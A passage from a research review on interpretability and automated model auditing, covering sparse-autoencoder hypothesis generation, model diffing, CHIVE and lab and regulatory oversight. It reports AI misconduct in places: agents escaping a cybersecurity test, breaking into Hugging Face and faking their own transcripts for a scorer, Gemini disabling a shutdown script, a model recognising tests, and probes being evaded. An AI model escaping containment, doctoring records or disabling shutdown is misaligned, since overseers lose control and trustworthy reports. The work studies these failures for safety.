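An agent can also infer a property from the system itself. In *Finding Bugs with Claude and Property-based Testing* (2026), Anthropic's Frontier Red Team describes an agent that infers general properties a piece of software ought to have, then searches for inputs that violate them. This suits software because the surrounding code often makes the intention clear. Rozier warns that when engineers extract specifications from existing code, the code in effect becomes the specification. The danger is greater for a neural network, which has no separate record of what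 its developers intended. If a model flatters every user, an agent that infers rules from its behaviour could conclude that flattery is a requirement, and a verifier would then confirm that the model meets it.

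## Methods that let the machine propose the question

A verifier needs a property to check and an auditing agent usually needs a seed instruction, so both can miss a fault that nobody has imagined. With some newer methods, a researcher supplies only a collection of texts, a pair of models or a log of ordinary conversations, and the software returns hypotheses about what is in them. The researcher no longer has to specify what to look for, but still decides where the software looks and which findings to keep.

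### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the uses of SAEs by whether the researcher can name the concept beforehand. The concept is an input when the researcher asks "Does this text mention dogs?" or wants a model to be less sycophantic. It is the output when the researcher asks what makes people click on a headline. The output may be a concept as familiar as surprise, and is unknown only in the sense that the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer.

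They use this distinction to explain why SAEs have a mixed record. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names. Other researchers found that prompting a model steered it better than an SAE did. In all these tests, researchers specified the concept in advance. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAEs a lower priority.

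Peng and colleagues give two reasons to expect better results when the concept is an output. First, an SAE loses some information when it rebuilds activations, which hurts detection, but it also produces a long list of specific candidate concepts, which prompting and ordinary classifiers don't. Second, an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery, because once it has suggested "surprise", a researcher can check every headline for surprise directly without using the feature again.

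The argument is sensible, but it rests on few studies, and one of its two main positive examples is a method developed by the researchers making the argument. AuditBench also fits the argument poorly, because its agents were looking for an unknown concept and SAEs hardly helped them. This may be because AuditBench offered nothing to rank the features by. A set of headlines comes with click rates, so a program can pick out the few features that matter, whereas the auditing agents had to guess which features were relevant.

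### From headlines to hypotheses

That method is HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. One of its datasets comes from the website Upworthy, which showed each reader one of two headlines for the same article, chosen at random, and recorded the clicks. The researchers supply the headlines and the results, and the program does the rest in three steps:

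1. *Build a list of features.* An existing model turns each headline into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. An SAE trained on those numbers then supplies the features.
2. *Select the features that predict clicks.* A regression gives each feature a weight, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
3. *Label them.* GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and names a concept that separates them. It does this three times, and the program keeps the label that best fits another 200 texts.

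For a numerical target, such as a restaurant's star rating, the second step minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\|y - Z\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

Here $y$ holds the target values for the $N$ texts, $Z$ holds the feature activations, and $\beta$ holds the weights. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features with nonzero weights. The program adjusts $\lambda$ until the number of remaining features equals the number of hypotheses the user wants.

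A feature that predicts clicks is no use if its label is wrong. Movva and colleagues measure how well a concept predicts the target by its separation, the difference between the average target value of texts with the concept and of texts without it. For a target between 0 and 1, they prove that the label's separation can differ from the feature's by at most

$$\frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\text{concept absent}],\ \Pr[\text{feature inactive}])}$$

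Precision is how often the feature activates when the concept is present, and recall is how often the concept is present when the feature activates. Suppose a feature activates on 5% of texts and has a separation of 0.30, and its label has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8. The bound on the loss of separation is then 0.2/0.95, or 0.21, so the theorem guarantees only that the label's separation is at least 0.09. A fairly good label can therefore lose much of the feature's separation, although the actual loss is often smaller.

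The researchers tested the hypotheses on headlines they hadn't given the program. A language model marked which headlines contained each concept. Of 20 hypotheses, 15 were statistically significant. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock beat their rivals 16 percentage points more often than other headlines did, and headlines with a question for the reader did so 12 points less often. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods. On 114,000 speeches, the whole procedure took 18 minutes and cost $1.29.

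Hypotheses that predict well can still offer little insight. On the restaurant reviews, a rival method predicted ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but it used hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which is hardly more than a description of a low rating. HypotheSAEs produced more specific hypotheses about food poisoning and rude staff.

The choice of target also decides much of the question in advance. If the target is clicks, the second step drops a feature for misleading headlines unless those headlines get more or fewer clicks than others. Pooling all the texts can also hide a pattern. Suppose questions raise a headline's success by ten points in health stories and lower it by ten in politics, with equal numbers of each. The overall effect is zero, so the program discards the feature. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text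 Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for such conditions, but the researcher has to specify them.

### What changed between two models?

Model diffing uses a second model in place of the target variable. A developer who has just retrained a model can ask what changed without first listing the possible changes. Many diffing tools compare the models' internals. A *crosscoder*, for example, learns one dictionary of features for both models, so a feature found only in the retrained model appears to be something it learned during retraining.

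Crosscoders can also show differences that don't exist. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that the usual way of training them can mark a concept as unique to the retrained model when both models have it. A different training objective substantially reduced the problem. Crosscoders have also performed poorly when retraining changes only one narrow behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adjusted the training to favour directions that change between the models. On ten models with planted changes, such as false facts and secret words, their version beat SAE-based methods and matched a method that uses no SAE.

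Other methods need only the models' replies, so an outsider can apply them to a commercial model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods. Both start with a pair of models' replies to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

In the simpler method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of replies, a program groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis. The other method adapts the one in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A third model reads all the replies, and a program looks for SAE features that activate more often on one model's replies than on the other's. An earlier post by the same researchers, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, likens the features to tags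 on each text, which together supply many possible hypotheses.

Kempf and colleagues then had a language model check each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. They kept two numbers separate. The frequency $f$ is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears at all, and the accuracy $a$ is how often, when it does appear, it points to the right model. Earlier work had combined them in a score equivalent to

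$$f\,(2a - 1)$$

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but is right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. For an auditor, the rare but reliable difference is usually the one to investigate.

The two methods did about equally well overall. Both found that the newer of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, and a direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of replies, up from 0.7%. The SAE method described the change as more vertical bars and hyphens. Both methods also worked on a version of Qwen that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The table shows three of the resulting hypotheses, each with an interest rating from 1 to 5, averaged across three language models.

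| Hypothesis about the retrained Qwen | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 |
| Gives much shorter replies | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 |
| Uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harm | SAE | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 |

The ratings are hard to defend, because a developer would surely rather know that a model gives dangerous advice than that it uses more connecting words when it does. The raters' instructions favor specific, non-obvious hypotheses, which may explain the result. A team that read only the top-rated hypotheses could miss the plainest statement of the problem.

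Both methods failed on a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman. They detected that its replies were shorter and more repetitive, but this was a side effect of the training. The planted assumption does appear when someone asks "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts had much chance of revealing it. In 200 replies from each model to each of those 57 prompts, both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A search through 19,855 prompts gave the same result. The behaviour was barely present in the replies the methods compared, so they hadn't overlooked it.

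### Hypotheses about agents in training

Developers can also compare a model with its own earlier self. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Qwen model as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. The records of its games were far too long for anyone to read in full, so the researchers generated hypotheses about how its behaviour changed in three ways:

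- Language models summarised each game, then each batch of games, and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed hypotheses from the summaries.
- An SAE on a separate model read the games, and a program picked out features whose activation rose or fell during training.
- A language model combined related features of that kind into groups, such as several that all concerned Napoleon and royal titles.

Three developers of the training environment rated 54 of the hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They rated a hypothesis "helpful" if they would want to explore it further and "interpretable" if they could easily apply it to new examples. The researchers then tested whether the hypotheses were informative by giving a language model one excerpt from early in training and one from late, and having it identify which was which, with and without the hypothesis.

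| Source of hypotheses | Helpful | Interpretable | Useful for telling early from late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 21% (3 of 14) |
| Grouped SAE features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 90% (26 of 29) |
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 45% (9 of 20) |

The hypotheses that experts liked best were the least useful in the test. The test itself probably explains part of the gap, because the excerpts were only 250 tokens long. A hypothesis about a player's strategy over a whole game is hard to apply to a passage that short, while a feature for imperial titles can be identified from a single phrase. For these figures, the researchers also took one excerpt in each pair from text that showed the hypothesised behaviour, which suits features that seldom activate.

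A study with 32 volunteers gave a similar but weaker result. People's accuracy improved with the hypotheses for 7 of 12 groups of features and with 1 of 6 hypotheses from summaries. A hypothesis about spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, and one about negotiating in foreign languages lowered it by 28. The figures for each hypothesis are rough because they rest on about 15 responses. Still, both studies suggest that a developer's sense that a hypothesis is worth pursuing is a poor guide to whether it is true.

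The most interesting discovery required both the SAE and a person. During training, the model earned a small reward for each message it sent to other players, and one feature showed that it had begun sending duplicates. While investigating, the researchers noticed that it was also writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. Nobody had thought to ask whether a habit encouraged by the reward would spread to an activity the reward didn't cover.

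### CHIVE: from an odd reply to its cause

The methods so far report that something differs, but not why. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues present CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and runs experiments to explain it. It has four steps:

1. *Sample.* The target model writes 30 replies to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from WildChat.
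2. *Screen.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour. It writes a question about the cause, along with a yes-or-no test for whether a reply shows the behaviour. The test stays fixed from then on.
3. *Investigate.* An agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, one per experiment. The target writes 30 new replies each time, and another model applies the yes-or-no test to them.
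4. *Verify.* A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies `max` by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds down and adds `min`. With inputs of 10 and 2, it can therefore return anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was usually 2 to 9. The investigating agent's question was why Gemma made this error.

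| Change to the prompt | Replies with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 17% |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7% |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two inputs do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

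The agent concluded that the two names together suggest a range, and that Gemma follows them rather than the arithmetic. The experiments support this well and rule out the surrounding script as the cause. But the agent's report goes too far in treating the last row as refuting the idea that Gemma was being polite about a bug, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate.

The researchers expected mistakes of this kind. They consider many of the explanations partly wrong or incomplete, so they rely only on the measured effect of each edit. An investigation costs about $1.90. The results can be hard to guess. In another case, a user wanted a light-hearted comedy and the model wrote a story of psychological decline. The cause was the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy.

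The measured effects can also serve as training data. Two Qwen models trained on them became much better at predicting how edits would change their own replies, and did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But a Llama model trained on the same data predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well as Qwen3-8B did, so Qwen3-8B had no special insight into itself. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and they misled the strongest models that read them.

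### Would reading the activations have helped?

Karvonen and colleagues also used their thousands of measured effects to test interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. A predicting agent received a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It could also question an activation oracle, read descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder, or look up active SAE features. The table gives AUROC scores (0.5 is chance) on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

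| What the agent could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three agents, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. Results were no better with more tool calls, with a different target model, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

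To find out why, the researchers examined the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only three claims (0.6%). Reading the description of every token, not just those the agent had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. The researchers didn't run the same count for the other two tools. Vaguer clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what the agent could work out from the conversation.

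Sometimes the clues misled the agent. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent decided that changing the default wouldn't matter, but changing it stopped the behaviour completely. Without the descriptions, the agent had leaned towards the right answer.

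These tools had done better on planted faults, which often stand out in a model's activations because nothing in the conversation accounts for them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that in natural cases the cause is part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, and the activations contain it along with everything else in the prompt. The result leaves open whether interpretability tools can find causes. The agents could only read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The tools also matter most where no edit can settle the question, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of a test affected its behaviour.

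Advocates of these tools often say the tools are for generating hypotheses, not for deciding which is right. Karvonen and colleagues tested this use on four examples from the paper that introduced natural-language autoencoders, including the English prompts that Claude answered in Russian. They described each behaviour to older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five guesses. For every example, the cause the autoencoder had revealed was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. So the tool may not have been necessary to think of badly translated training data as the cause of the Russian answers, although it was still useful as evidence.

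The older Claude models received a description of the odd behaviour and had to guess only its cause, whereas the AuditBench agents didn't know which behaviour was odd. The older models' results therefore need not contradict AuditBench's finding that generating the right hypothesis was the hard part. Once someone has noticed that a model replies in Russian, a few guesses at the cause help a lot. CHIVE's screening step automates that noticing, and it took its developers more manual work than any other step.

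### The sample, the standard and the filter

All four methods generate hypotheses that their users didn't supply, but people still decide what to search, what counts as a finding and what to throw away.

| Method | What it searches | What counts as a finding | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Texts with a target variable | A concept that predicts the target | Every feature beyond the number requested |
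| Model diffing from replies (language-model version) | Two models' replies to 1,000 prompts | A difference between the models | Groups in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model |
| Diplomacy study (grouped features) | 900 games from one training run | A change during training | Features that a language model rates below 3 out of 5 for interest |
| CHIVE | 30 replies to each of 4,714 prompts | Behaviour that a language model rates as unexpected | Behaviour in fewer than 30% of replies, and poorly supported explanations |

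"Unexpected" was hard to define. When Karvonen and colleagues gave the screening model only a written standard, it flagged dull behaviours with little variety. They reviewed its choices by hand, revised the instructions many times, collected 185 rated examples and included five of them in each request. The screening model therefore applies its developers' sense of what is surprising. If the developers had grown used to flattery, for instance, the model could score it as normal and CHIVE would never investigate it.

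The filters are there for good reasons, but they can remove what an auditor most wants to see. CHIVE ignores rare behaviour because 30 replies are too few to measure it reliably, so sabotage in one reply out of 30 would fall far below its threshold. The 65% rule in model diffing removes noise but could also remove a real change that goes in both directions. If retraining made a model refuse more medical questions and fewer legal ones, a group of differences about refusals might split evenly between the two models, and the program would drop it.

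Filters also affect the conclusions researchers draw. To test interpretability tools, CHIVE's developers kept only claims with a concrete cause that a single repeatable edit could reveal, which reduced 4,433 claims about Gemma to 1,294. They found that the tools were no more helpful on the full set, so the filter doesn't explain the test's result. But behaviour with several interacting causes is harder for this kind of experiment to explain, and the researchers report that more capable models produced fewer behaviours with a concrete cause.

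No filter matters if the behaviour never appears in the sample. Suppose that a fault occurs on one prompt in 10,000. The chance that a random sample of 4,714 prompts contains none of them is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{4714} \approx 0.62$$

A larger sample from the same source would help with this fault, but not with faults that the source's prompts can't trigger. CHIVE uses only conversations of 400 to 8,000 characters, because very short prompts tend to produce generic behaviour. That rule would exclude "What should I wear to a wedding?", the question that reveals Gemma's assumption about the user. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have exposed the assumption, or that researchers could choose prompts likely to bring it out. But researchers could choose such prompts only if they already suspected that the model was making assumptions about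 gender.

The source of the prompts affects which faults can appear. Karvonen and colleagues also ran CHIVE on conversations that Petri had generated from 173 seed instructions, and it worked without modification. Those conversations include high-stakes situations that are rare in ordinary chats, but the choice of seeds limits the search.

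## Who sets the questions in practice

The people who write seed instructions and set filters work within other people's decisions. Their team has already decided which problems to study, and if another company owns the model, that company decides how much of it they can examine. Regulators can require some tests. Experts in other fields, and even the models being studied, might have a larger role in choosing questions in future, but there is little evidence yet on how well that would work.

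### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now picks problems that bear on how well things go when artificial general intelligence arrives, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which researchers can score on today's models in place of a goal they can't yet test. If the goal is to uncover a future model's hidden aims, the proxy task might be an auditing game like the one Marks and colleagues ran.

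Their main regret concerns SAEs, which occupied the team for much of 2024. The team graded SAEs on how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features, and the scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower error would let a researcher do. They learned more from a practical test, which mostly contradicted their prediction that classifiers built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. They concluded, much as Peng and colleagues did, that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for studying known ones.

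Their example of good work is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Henry (2026) summarises in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. The model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in its activations that represented this suspicion, for instance by comparing a sentence that introduces a fictional scenario with one that introduces a real one. When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it also took the misaligned action in up to 8 or 9% of cases. Steering in random directions had neither effect.

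Nanda and colleagues present this as a broken test that interpretability repaired, and they describe the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass. According to Henry, Anthropic has a milder reading, which is that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Most steering settings produced rates between 0 and 5%, and even the highest rate was no worse than the previous model's 11% or so. The case still shows why the DeepMind team likes questions of this kind. An audit had run into trouble, and a simple method gave the auditors an answer they could use. SAE features did no better than the simple directions.

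This standard excludes a lot of existing research. Nanda and colleagues want stronger justification for work on tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and on models with planted faults, because its findings may not carry over to the best current models. Four of the six circuits on which Haklay and colleagues tested their agent came from versions of GPT-2, and AuditBench consists entirely of models with planted faults. The DeepMind team also tries to learn within two weeks whether a line of research is working and drops it if it shows no promise, which favours questions that can be answered quickly.

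On December 3, 2026, Anthropic announced a similar change. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work within about 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that a model's written output may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have now attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when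 it acted.

The two teams also work differently. As Nanda and colleagues describe it, Lindsey's team starts from an interesting question or an odd behaviour, tries whatever seems promising, and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check. DeepMind's team usually chooses a task early. Choosing a task early makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves but narrows what they can discover. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would get an excellent score on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies strategically.

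### Objections to the change

One commenter on DeepMind's announcement argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will prove useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest advances, though they disagree among themselves about how much of it there should be. They reply that researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because they enjoy it. Neither side offers figures, and famous discoveries are weak evidence for undirected research, since few people remember the investigations driven by curiosity that led nowhere.

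*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods take extra effort, yet have to compete with methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. It warns that the interpretability work that survives will be whatever scored better than those methods on a metric, which may not be the work that best explained how the model operates. That risk is real, but ignoring such comparisons is risky too, as DeepMind's team learned after spending months improving a score it couldn't interpret.

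Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes the premise that full understanding is a long way off. The field turned to SAEs largely because so many neurons seemed polysemantic, like one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model they studied most in the early years. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. If large language models are similar, agents could study neurons and circuits directly and in large numbers, and researchers would have less need to limit which questions they ask. But the evidence for the largest models is thin, since, as Henry points out, it comes from preliminary audits, and the only graph of a trillion-parameter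 model shows a hand-picked part.

### Defaults that others inherit

Researchers elsewhere often start with someone else's tool, and so with the questions its developers chose. For example, Petri's default seeds led AuditBench's agents to look for sabotage. Datasets have the same effect. Kempf et al. and Karvonen et al. both took prompts from WildChat, so both searches had trouble finding faults that ordinary chatbot conversations don't trigger.

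Default seed lists let researchers compare results, and a small team that had to write 170 seeds before its first test might never run one. But if a second team uses the same list and finds no fault, that result is less reassuring than it seems, because the team has mostly repeated the first team's questions.

### What developers let outsiders examine

Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, review several of its risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and it chose the claim that METR judged. METR said afterwards that outside groups should also make their own assessments, which might consider different threats, and that its procedure would not hold up if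 a developer tried to game the review.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again provided the unredacted report, and METR reviewed both the report's argument and the redactions in the public version. It found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

The next review, in May, was much more critical. METR (2026) assessed another Anthropic report's account of the risks of AI automating AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Many of its objections concerned a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the company's models. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. An outside reviewer can therefore catch badly posed questions, provided the developer discloses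 how it asked them.

The developer often reveals only part of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the same report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic but did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out.

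Investigators may have even less access after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry recounts that METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They couldn't question the main model involved, an internal research model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

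Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either. The investigators could study what the agents had written and done, but not what the model had been computing. Even access to the model's activations might not have been enough. DeepMind's team had warned seven months earlier that most existing interpretability techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length.

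### What regulators can require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. The chapter on safety and security lists four risks that signatories must always consider, even if their researchers find other subjects more interesting: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

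The code also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's abilities. This comes close to a duty to look for questions that nobody has asked, but it is hard to enforce. A developer might run an auditing agent on seeds written by its own staff and report finding nothing surprising. A regulator who suspected that the search was too narrow would have trouble proving it without knowing what the search had missed.

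Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed an assessment, or they searched for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any. Independent evaluators are most useful if they choose some of the tests themselves, because those who only rerun the developer's tests can catch mistakes in the results but are unlikely to notice a missing question.

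### A doctor questions a diagnosis

The people who rely on a model's answers often know things that its developers don't. In January 2026, Barez published a research agenda for a system that would let such people question a model and correct it. The main example is a family doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis and asks, "Why do you think that?" The system might reply that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common in that age group. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a smaller group in which iron deficiency looks different, and says so in ordinary language. An interpretability agent would then do five things:

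1. Turn the correction into a hypothesis about which parts of the model contain the faulty assumption.
2. Locate those parts, for example by tracing the circuit behind this one answer.
3. Compare several ways of editing the model, and choose the one that corrects the error with the least damage.
4. Make the edit permanent.
5. Check that the correction carries over to similar cases and that the model can still diagnose iron deficiency when it should, then report the change to the doctor.

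The first step determines most of what follows. The doctor's remark could mean that the model gives too much weight to age, that it misunderstands iron deficiency, or that it knows nothing about this group of patients. Each hypothesis would lead to a different edit. A doctor who can't read circuits would have to trust the agent's choice or ask it to explain the alternatives.

Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice a mistake. Another of the agenda's examples shows, perhaps unintentionally, why noticing the mistake requires an expert. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The system reports that features for air travel and jet lag were inactive, which Barez treats as a sign that the model overlooked a more likely explanation. But jet lag doesn't cause shortness of breath. A doctor would worry about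 a blood clot in the lung, which is more likely after a long flight and can be fatal. An explanation that compared only infection with jet lag would omit the most urgent possibility, and a doctor is much more likely than an interpretability researcher to notice the omission.

Permanent edits would also give each expert power over other people's patients, because one doctor's correction would change the answers that every other doctor received. Barez's agent would test for side effects, but somebody would still have to choose the tests and decide what to do when two doctors disagreed. In a short announcement of the agenda, Barez argues that the success of such corrections should be the ultimate test of interpretability, rather than plausible explanations or scores on proxy tasks. The agenda is still a proposal. It lists eight research questions and planned experiments, but no results yet show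 that a doctor's doubt can reliably be turned into a good hypothesis about a model's internals.

### Letting the model guide the inquiry

A model could also help decide what people ask about it. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Been Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that people learn about a model through a conversation in which the model tries to teach them. The model keeps track of what the user understands and adapts its explanations to match. If a chemist asks why a model prefers one molecule to another, the model might notice that the chemist is missing a concept, explain it, and suggest a question that the chemist couldn't have thought of without that concept.

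This approach addresses a problem that most other methods don't. People can't ask about a concept they don't have, and a very capable model may use many such concepts. Been Kim and colleagues accept that the approach gives up some completeness to allow conversation, and that it is less suitable when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. They also expect it to be difficult to evaluate because the user's responses are part of the method, so two people could learn quite different things from the same model.

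A model that chooses what to explain could avoid mentioning a fault without lying, by learning what interests a user and staying on those subjects. The incident at OpenAI shows that models sometimes try to influence what people read about them. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful fakery, all of it small, and METR couldn't rule out better attempts it had missed. These agents were trying to do well in a test, not to teach anyone, so their behaviour doesn't refute Been Kim and colleagues' proposal, but it suggests that investigators need other evidence to compare with a model's account of itself.

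Henry recommends probes, small classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations and don't depend on what the model writes. Someone still has to choose the concept, so a probe is better suited to checking the model's account than to replacing the questions the model might suggest. Probes can also fail. Bailey and colleagues reduced one probe's detection rate to zero, but they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

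### What people miss when they stop reading

The more of an investigation people automate, the fewer of the model's outputs they read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) that reading outputs can change what people want to measure. They built a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs, and studied nine practitioners as they used it. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to revise their criteria, which the researchers called *criteria drift*. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs participants had seen, so participants could not have written them all in advance.

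A study of nine people can show that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is or whether the new criteria are better. Graders who see the same fault many times might also get used to it and stop marking it. Still, developing CHIVE similarly required repeated revisions to its written definition of "unexpected" after reviews of what it flagged.

The effect on an audit could be large. Suppose an auditor defines deception as stating something false, and a judge model finds it in 20 of 1,000 transcripts, so the auditor reports a rate of 2%. In another 60 transcripts, the target model misleads the user with statements that are literally true. If the auditor read some of those 60, they might decide to count them as deception too, which would raise the rate to 8%. Rechecking the judge's work would not reveal the problem, because the judge applied the original definition correctly.

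Reading a model's reasoning can also show that a question rests on a false assumption. Nanda and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one before finishing them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The researchers began by reading its written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Someone who knew only how often the model disabled the script might have searched its activations for a drive to survive.

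The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is similar. The misalignment rate was zero, but the model's remarks about being tested gave Anthropic a reason to doubt that result. Steering then helped the researchers find out how much the model's suspicions mattered. They got their question from the model's outputs and much of the answer from its activations. This approach will work less well if models put less of their reasoning into words, as Lindsey expects them to.

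People don't have to read everything to get some of this benefit. In the deception example, an auditor who read 50 transcripts at random would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 60 misleading ones:

$$1 - (1-0.06)^{50} \approx 0.95$$

For a fault that appears in one transcript in 1,000, the chance would be only about 5%. Reading a small random sample is therefore a good way to improve the definition of a common behaviour, but finding a rare one requires an automated search or a good guess about where to look.

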